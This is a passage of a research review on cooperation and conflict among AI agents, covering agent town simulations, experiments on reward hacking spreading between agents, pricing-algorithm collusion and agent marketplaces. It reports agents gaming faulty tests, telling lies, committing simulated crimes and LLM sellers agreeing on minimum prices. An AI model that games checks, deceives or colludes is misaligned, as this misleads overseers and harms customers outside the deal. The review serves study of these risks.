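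The roles assigned to Grok also differed between the two worlds. In the Grok world, the fighting in the first 90 minutes involved Blackbox, the conflict mediator Anchor and the resource strategist Flora. In the mixed world, Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini. The comparison is between Grok in all ten roles and Grok in only three of them. Akkil and colleagues say that the model matters more than the role, citing the risk researcher Kade, who had a crime rate of 3.6 per cent on Grok and 0.07 per cent on Claude. But agents on the same model differed widely. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, and two of them committed 216 of that world's 237 crimes. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would give a fairer test of Grok.

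Retaliation could explain much of the rest. In the Grok world, agents kept returning punches until the population died out. Three Grok agents in a mixed town had fewer partners likely to hit back. If retaliation is the explanation, the other agents did affect the Grok agents' behavior, but through how they treated them rather than through any norm the Grok agents learned.

Kade committed all three of the Claude agents' violations in the mixed world, and these fit a similar explanation. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But an agent with a fixed rule of retaliating only when attacked would behave the same way, and would commit no crimes in a world where nobody attacked it. Deception by Claude agents,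 unlike their violations, decreased in the mixed world. The two Claude agents there told none of the 12 verified lies, while Gemini agents told 10.

Small differences between these rates mean little. The table counts Kade's threat as a violation, although the paper's list of crimes doesn't include intimidation, and the paper attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues ran each condition several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but the numbers varied, and the figures here come from only one run per condition. They also used cheaper versions of each company's models, so the results may not hold for the flagship models.

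Emergence AI also has a commercial interest, since it owns the platform and, as its chief executive explains in Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), focuses on autonomous systems for businesses. The announcement ends with a call for formally verified safety architectures. The other models in a group could still have an effect, since in simpler games one partner can make a mixed group fail and lasting payoff gaps can open between models. But the town experiment cannot separate such an effect from those of roles, retaliation and chance.

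The second season, which began on 29 June 2026, kept the same roles and added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* reports that the company announced the results in September. The researchers ran seven worlds for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Because the researchers staged the shocks, these episodes show how agents can react to such shocks, but not how often similar episodes would occur otherwise.

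### How cheating spreads

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that agents copy one another, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

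Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass. Cheating did not harm the teammates, so this was not a social dilemma. The experiments are evidence about how rule-breaking spreads, and only indirectly about cooperation.

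The table shows results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The record is a file listing the code that teammates submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, it also includes a label for each submission.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
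| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Part of the effect came from apparent permission. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. Adding a later line about an audit reversing the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents can also learn a working method from a cheat in the record, which may be why many copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them.

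All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 also copied it when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt. Most of the copying therefore did not require another agent's example.

Cheating also depended on what remained in the prompt. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 per cent after an accepted cheat and 32 per cent after an empty record. This is the pattern expected from in-context adaptation.

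Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent had six neighbours and could see their unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. This comparison probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because a problem that tempts everyone also makes an agent more likely to have a cheating neighbour. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

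Models differed greatly in how readily they copied cheating. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another experiment found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so the finer details may not apply to other models.

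### A trained cooperative minority

If bad conduct can spread through text, good conduct might too. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, teammates give their arguments in turn, then vote on whether the team cooperates (black) or defects (red). Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds have higher stakes, and the last counts ten times as much as an ordinary round.

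The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and selected examples in which it cooperated and justified this by the common good, whatever the other team had done. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on these examples and placed copies of it among untrained teammates. In scenarios not used in training, teams without a trained agent cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. One trained agent raised this to 62.2 per cent, and five raised it to 95.6 per cent.

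A control experiment suggests that cooperative training accounts for only part of the gain from adding one cooperative agent. Adding one agent trained on general reasoning examples, with no special emphasis on cooperation, raised the rate to 41 per cent. Compared with this control, cooperative training added about 21 percentage points rather than 37. Adding more agents with general training did not raise the rate further, but adding more cooperative agents did.

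Arguments seem to matter more than votes. When Hsing and colleagues let the trained agent state its vote but not argue for it, the cooperation rate with one such agent on the team fell from 62 to 38 per cent. The results with three or four silent agents are harder to interpret. Three votes out of five are a majority, so a team with three agents that always vote black would always cooperate, but the reported rate was 50 per cent. Either the silent agents sometimes voted red, or the figure also includes an opposing team that kept defecting.

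The researchers also removed the trained agents from teams that had reached stable cooperation and replaced them with untrained ones. Cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams that had contained one trained agent, and from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams that had contained three. The untrained agents may have continued to cooperate because they had adopted a norm, but they could also have been reciprocating, because their prompt still showed the outcome of the previous round. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot fully separate the two explanations.

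The same method can spread defection. An agent trained to argue for defecting reduced cooperation among untrained Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

Larger teams were easier to convert. In teams of ten or fifteen, one trained agent raised cooperation to at least 98 per cent, because every teammate heard its arguments. This seems to contradict Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups cooperate less, but the games differ. In the Red-Black Game, the vote binds the whole team, so no member can free-ride on its teammates. When Hsing and colleagues used a public goods game, in which each agent chooses its own contribution, four trained agents raised the untrained agents' average contribution only from 58.5 to 73.4.

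Influence also spread less easily when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive, the researchers mixed trained agents with an altruistic character into a neutral population. Attempted trades between neutral agents succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time when there were no trained agents, 34.5 per cent when a fifth of the population was trained and 38.2 per cent when half was. The differences were larger late in the run, when the success rate was 17.9 per cent with no trained agents, 9.7 per cent with a fifth trained and 55.3 per cent with half trained.

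## What has been observed among deployed agents

Pricing offers the best comparison between sandbox and real-world behavior. Sellers have used pricing software for years, economists have simulated similar software, and many sellers' prices are public. Records of language-model agents dealing with one another in real use are newer and much more limited.

### How simulated sellers learned to keep prices high

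For *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two algorithms sold competing products in a simulated market. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller 1 sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

units per potential customer, for a profit of $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. A lower price attracts customers from the other seller and also people who would otherwise buy nothing.

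If each seller plays a best response in a single period, both charge about 1.47. If they maximise their joint profit, as a monopolist would, both charge about 1.93. The table shows what this demand formula implies at these two prices and at 1.78, where many of the simulated pairs settled. Customers' surplus is the value buyers place on their purchases minus what they pay.

| Price of both products | Profit per seller | Customers' surplus | Total for sellers and customers |
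|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.715 | 1.16 |
| 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.440 | 1.09 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1.00 |

The sellers face a social dilemma in which keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. If both charge 1.78, their cooperation rate is 100 per cent and their equality score is 1. Together they earn 0.200 more than at the competitive price, but their customers lose 0.275. Agents can therefore score high on cooperation while harming people outside the game. The same would be true of the Cournot agents described earlier, whose restraint raised earnings per unit from 5 to 7.5.

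Like the agents in Gathering, the algorithms used Q-learning and made fewer random choices over time. They remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. A session ended once neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods on average at mid-range settings. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

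Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level. Across a wide range of learning settings, the algorithms reached 70 to 90 per cent. They averaged 85 per cent in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions. With three sellers the average was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut profit to 16 per cent. This agrees with repeated-game theory, unlike the result in Gathering, where agents that cared more about the future were more aggressive.

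The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period and let both continue with their learned strategies. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one drops to about 1.60. It earns 0.355 in that period, 0.032 more than before. If both then charge about 1.54, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than before the cut, so the seller that cut first loses more in the first period of the price war than it gained by undercutting. When all later periods were counted, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

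### Whether retaliation is what keeps them high

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to reward high prices and punish cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the price war and the recovery in 1,024 new pairs but question this interpretation. They switched learning off and ran further tests on the finished strategies:

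- When they forced one algorithm to raise its price, the other still responded with a cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same price cycle. Such a pair returns to its old prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it.
- They matched each algorithm with a scripted seller that started with a high price and played grim trigger. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the algorithms had undercut this seller.
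- When they paired algorithms from different training runs, prices fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 per cent.
- A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible plan against the same partner would have raised an algorithm's profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

The last result means that the learned response deters a simple price cut but not a well-planned series of prices. The algorithms kept their prices high partly because they had stopped experimenting and never found such a plan. Longer training reduced the gain from such a plan but did not eliminate it. The gain was still 10.4 per cent with five pairs trained until they met the stopping rule of Calvano and colleagues.

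Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before recovering, which the researchers consider hard to explain as a mechanical return. But a system can pass through low prices on its way back to a single resting point, so this observation does not rule out a mechanical return. Their control runs are stronger evidence that reactions matter, because algorithms without memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, priced close to the competitive level.

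Slow learning is another reason to doubt that these results matter in practice. At one price change a minute, 850,000 periods take about 590 days. Newer algorithms need less time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), algorithms that could set any price reached collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, or about 35 days at the same pace. Learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. In the others, such a cut would typically have gained only hundredths of a per cent. These figures are for one-period cuts, which the algorithms of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also deterred.

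It is also uncertain how closely these algorithms resemble commercial software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time, so researchers can see prices across the whole industry. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. According to their 2021 draft, the data cover January 2016 to December 2018.

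No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' pricing behaviour. Two of the four researchers explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, the team looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, the response to crude oil prices and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software.

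Stations that adopt early may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because head office may support adoption for reasons unrelated to any single station. The method would still mislead if a brand changed other parts of its pricing policy at the same time.

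On average, adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 per cent compared with markets without adopters, while MSI (2024) gives 30 per cent in its description of a webinar with Ershov held that year. The 2021 draft, which used three measures instead of four and classed 30 per cent of stations as adopters, reports a price increase of 4 euro cents per litre in two-station markets where both had adopted.

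These differences between markets are the main evidence that the software weakened competition, because software that only predicted demand better should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

Two other findings resemble the simulations. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if it needed time to learn. Adopters facing other adopters also became more likely to match a price cut immediately, which removes most of the gain from undercutting, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The German stations reacted more selectively than the simulated pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which cut prices after increases as well as after cuts.

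However, a programmer can write a price-matching rule in a few lines, so matching does not prove that the software learned to do it. All the stations in a market might also use the same supplier, whose software could coordinate their prices through shared data. Clark and Ershov note that the data do not show which product each station uses. Plaintiffs alleged this kind of coordination in more than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

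### When coordination lowers prices

More recent evidence from Amazon shows that coordination between sellers' algorithms can also benefit customers. For *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao searched Amazon for 2,382 popular keywords every three hours from April 2024 to April 2025. They recorded prices, rankings and sponsored listings on the first page of results.

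Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* summarises research which found that prices were lower in categories where pricing algorithms were common and shoppers compared few products, and higher where shoppers compared more. The proposed explanation is that sellers also bid against one another for advertising slots, and their algorithms learn to bid less. This lowers the sellers' costs, and they pass part of the saving on to customers. In the researchers' model, Amazon loses advertising income but more than makes up for it through commissions on additional sales.

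Lower bids and higher prices can both result from sellers competing less aggressively with one another, but they affect customers in opposite ways. Berman and Zhao describe their evidence as correlational. Toothpaste and electronics differ in many ways besides how much people comparison-shop for them, so the data are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it.

People can also override what their algorithms have learned. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with an algorithm that cooperated when others did and punished a price cut for one period. When participants could choose whether to use the algorithm and could override it, the experiment found only limited evidence that it favoured collusion.

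### Language models as sellers

Neither field study identifies language models as the price-setters, so the evidence on them comes from tests. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in repeated markets similar to those of Calvano and colleagues. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and the researchers found that concern about price wars contributed to the result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that "autonomous algorithmic collusion" in this work refers to high prices that nobody designed the system to produce, with or without an agreement.

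Some models make explicit agreements when they can communicate. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which the agents' only goal was to maximise their own profit. Models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. These agents would score well on an evaluation that counted only kept promises and cooperation among the sellers.

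Real sellers would differ more than copies of one model do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) analyses sellers that weight future profits differently, and concludes that this makes high prices harder to sustain because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for instance, the threat of permanent competition can sustain monopoly prices only if each seller's discount factor is at least about 0.4. A seller with a factor of 0.3 would do better to undercut, however patient its competitor is.

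### A marketplace run by agents

The best-documented case of language-model agents trading for people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and bargained in a Slack channel, and no person could approve or stop a deal.

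In a market Anthropic ran with every agent on Claude Opus 4.5, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic ran three other versions at the same time, but their deals were never carried out. One of these also used only Opus, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

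In the two mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would therefore get about $5 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

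Participants hardly noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave individual deals a fairness rating between 1 and 7, where a rating at either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly and 4 was the midpoint. Deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Averages near the midpoint are weak evidence of fairness, because deals that favour opposite sides cancel out.

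Anthropic did not report any measure of trust or reciprocity, or how buyers and sellers divided the gains from trade. The setting was unusually friendly, since the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and received their spending money from the organiser. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Because only the all-Opus market led to real exchanges, the comparison between models is closer to a sandbox result than to an observation of agents in use.

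Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is an entirely simulated market in which assistant agents shop for imaginary customers and service agents represent competing businesses. Microsoft built a simulation because, according to its announcement, researchers cannot safely study fairness and manipulation in live markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers only when the search tool worked ideally, and that results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A business that takes longer to prepare a better offer would lose out in such a market even if no agent intended to treat it unfairly.

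### Moltbook

Moltbook is much larger than Project Deal but offers less evidence about cooperation. It is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number of registered agents at over two million. Registration counts are a poor guide to how many agents were active or how many people were behind them.

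*MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 agents over one month in January and February 2026. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. However, their behaviour often did not match the characters they claimed to have, they showed little emotional reciprocity, and they rarely engaged in real dialogue.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), a study of the network of interactions, also found that most contact went in one direction. Network researchers usually measure reciprocity as the share of links that the other side returns. If a network has 100 links, each running from one agent to another it has commented on, and 20 of these form ten mutual pairs, reciprocity is 0.2. In a repeated game, reciprocity instead means giving something up for a partner that has helped. Because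 a comment takes almost no effort and may be hostile, an agent that comments back is not necessarily returning a favour, and one that doesn't reply is not defecting.

Low reciprocity may not be specific to AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* cites earlier research that found few mutual links in many human social-media networks too. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) therefore asks the more basic question of whether posting on Moltbook is a social exchange or only looks like one.

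It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* says that no human users take part in the interactions, but the study of structural divergence describes Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI, in which people choose the agents' prompts, goals and rules. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, subtitled "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", on an exposed Moltbook database. A striking post on Moltbook may therefore reflect a model's tendencies, its owner's instructions or direct human control.

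### What observation cannot settle

Few of these records contain the measures that sandbox studies use.

| Record | Sample | Period | Trust | Reciprocity | Fair division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol prices (Assad and colleagues) | Stations across Germany | Three years | Not measured | Responses to competitors' price changes | Not measured |
| Amazon searches (Berman and Zhao) | 2,382 keywords | One year | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
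| Project Deal (Anthropic) | 69 people, one agent each per market | One week | Not measured | Not measured | Participants' ratings only |
| Moltbook (*MoltNet*) | 148,000 agents | One month | Not measured | Emotional reciprocity in messages | Not measured |

Different strategies can produce the same behaviour, so better measures would not solve every problem. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that researchers cannot tell from market data why prices are high, because the data show only what one particular group of algorithms did together. To find the cause, a researcher has to freeze the software, force price changes in both directions and pair each algorithm with an unfamiliar partner. Outsiders cannot do this with a petrol company's system, but competition authorities might be able to. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test suspect algorithms in simulated markets before companies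 use them.

Unknown prompts cause a similar difficulty with language models. An agent on Moltbook that never answers comments may have no tendency to reciprocate, or its owner may have told it to only publish posts. In Emergence World, the researchers knew every agent's model and role and kept a log of its actions. An outside observer of Moltbook sees mainly the messages, and may not be able to tell whether a change in behaviour from one week to the next came from interaction between agents, a new model or an edited prompt.

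Comparison groups matter as much as access. The petrol study is the most informative of the four because it compares adopters with other stations, competitive markets with local monopolies, and full adoption with partial adoption. Project Deal assigned models at random, which supports its claim that Opus bargained better than Haiku. But it had no market in which the same employees bargained for themselves, so it cannot show whether agents made trade more or less fair. Moltbook would need to be compared with a forum that had the same layout, topics and voting rules but human members, and existing human networks are only a rough substitute.

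## How far sandbox findings carry over to deployed systems

Most findings about cooperation among AI agents can't be checked against field data in the way that economists can compare simulated sellers with real petrol stations. To judge how far these findings apply to deployed systems, one has to identify how the sandbox differs from deployment and look for experiments that change one of those differences.

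### Four differences between test and use

Engineers who train robots in simulators have long faced this problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply their approach to agents that run on language models. If ψ is any measure of behaviour, such as the cooperation rate, the gap for an agent with policy π is

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sandbox}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{use}}(\pi).$$

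Liu and colleagues trace the gap between sandboxes and deployed systems to differences in what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds and what it is rewarded for.

A sandbox harness lists every past move correctly and in the same format, whereas real inputs contain typos, irrelevant text and other languages. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which models understood a request and chose the right tool, but filled in its settings in the user's language where the software expected English. When the requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. Partners may mistake an agent that makes such errors for a defector when it meant to cooperate.

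A player in the prisoner's dilemma chooses between two actions, while a deployed agent may have to choose among dozens of tools with overlapping functions. Liu and colleagues propose testing how agents handle this by adding decoys, such as a second tool with the right name and an empty description. The GPT-5-mini agents died out in Emergence World, which has 120 tools, and this hints at how hard the choice can be.

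Actions also have more reliable results in a game than in a deployed system. A contribution in a game always arrives, but a real payment can time out or go through only in part. In the tournaments of written strategies, random errors alone removed much of the disadvantage of aggressive strategies. A deployed agent's partners can also change without notice.

Rewards in a sandbox differ from those in deployment because a score captures only part of what people want. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play customers in a customer-service test that checks the final state of a database. The players judged 70.6 per cent of the failed conversations successful, and 33 per cent of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The players can be wrong, since a customer may not notice a wrong entry. Caban (2026), in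 *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline-booking tasks.

### Melting Pot: familiar worlds, unfamiliar partners

The most systematic tests of transfer change only the agents' partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents in 21 simulated worlds, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup. They then stopped the training and tested the agents with unfamiliar bots in about 85 scenarios. The trained agents were the majority in some scenarios, while in others one or two of them joined a group of bots that had its own habits.

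The researchers trained selfish agents with each of three learning algorithms. Except in purely competitive games, they also trained prosocial versions, which shared their rewards during training. The table shows the average return of agents trained with one of the algorithms, OPRE, in a stag hunt, where hunting stag brings a high reward only if the partner also hunts stag, while hunting hare is safer but brings a smaller reward.

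| Agents | With their own group | Visiting stag hunters | Visiting hare hunters | Visiting players of grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| Prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| Random moves | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The prosocial agents did best among themselves but worse than the selfish agents with every kind of unfamiliar agent. With hare hunters, they earned little more than an agent that moved at random. The pattern was similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where prosocial OPRE agents earned 22.8 with their own group, against 7.1 for selfish agents, but earned less than the selfish agents in five of six test scenarios.

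Leibo and colleagues explain that defectors could exploit the prosocial agents because those agents had practised only with cooperators. This does not explain the low return among stag hunters, where cooperating was the right choice. Sharing rewards may be part of the reason, because an agent that profits from its partners' success has less need to earn anything itself.

Selfish training did not work in every game either. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The score also counts only what the tested agents earn. On average, the bots earned more when the tested agents were prosocial, so an agent with a low score may still have been a good partner.

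In another test, selfish OPRE agents played a game about running chemical reactions together. They earned 237.9 on average with the group they had trained in, but only 1.5 when all the players were copies of one member. The members had learned separate roles, and each relied on others to do the rest. A company that tests a varied team and then deploys many copies of its best member could run into the same problem.

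### What a winning score measured

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that opened the test to outside teams. The teams trained agents for four of the worlds and received scores on 51 scenarios with bots they had not seen. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best existing baseline.

High scores were not necessarily due to cooperation. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used labels that record which social skills each scenario demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Their statistical model gives each entry an ability $\theta_j$ for each of seven demands and a base rate ρ for demands that are absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product

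$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j,\\ \rho & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

An entry with ρ = 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 for reciprocity would score about 0.70 in a scenario with no demands and 0.37 in one that demands only reciprocity. It could still rank high if few scenarios tested reciprocity.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones had higher estimated abilities to reciprocate and follow conventions. The winner had written its agents' behaviour by hand for each world. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward. Their estimates are rough, because some demands appear in only a few scenarios and they kept only demands associated with lower scores.

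### The Concordia Contest

The corresponding test for language models took place in late 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, reported the results in December 2025. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of story:

- Friends choose a pub, although they prefer different ones and some may be closed.
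- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and talk before they choose.

Agents could attempt any action they could describe, and a game master, also running on a language model, decided what happened. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and teams could change only the harness around it. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with different places, times, group sizes and partners.

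The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Results varied greatly, and in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents stood out from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

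Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned the harness to those scenarios. The ranking also depended on which partners the agents had. The eventual winner had placed fourth in the qualifying rating for the final round, where the best agents played one another.

The low average is weak evidence about current models, because Gemma 2 9B was already small in 2024. All the agents used the same model, so the contest did not test the mixed-model groups in which other experiments found large payoff gaps. The contest's more lasting result is the drop in performance from public to new scenarios, which researchers cannot detect with a single set of prompts.

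### Simulated users and real ones

Deployed agents also deal with people, and developers often test them with a language model playing the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent on GPT-4o and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, and in 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have been a better customer, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data.

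The researchers then recruited people for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts, from never to always, so the simulated average was 50 per cent by design. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. The averages are close, but the errors at individual levels were large and partly cancelled out:

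- On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time.
- On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time.

Chance explains some of the first difference, since a task that fails five times in a row may succeed on the sixth attempt. It explains less of the second difference, although only three tasks were at that level.

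The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent of the time) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent). A test with one simulated customer would not show such a difference.

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Their agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks too easy because they gave all the details at once and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers described the differences to GPT-5 mini and asked it to adjust, some of its habits became more like people's, but its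 overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

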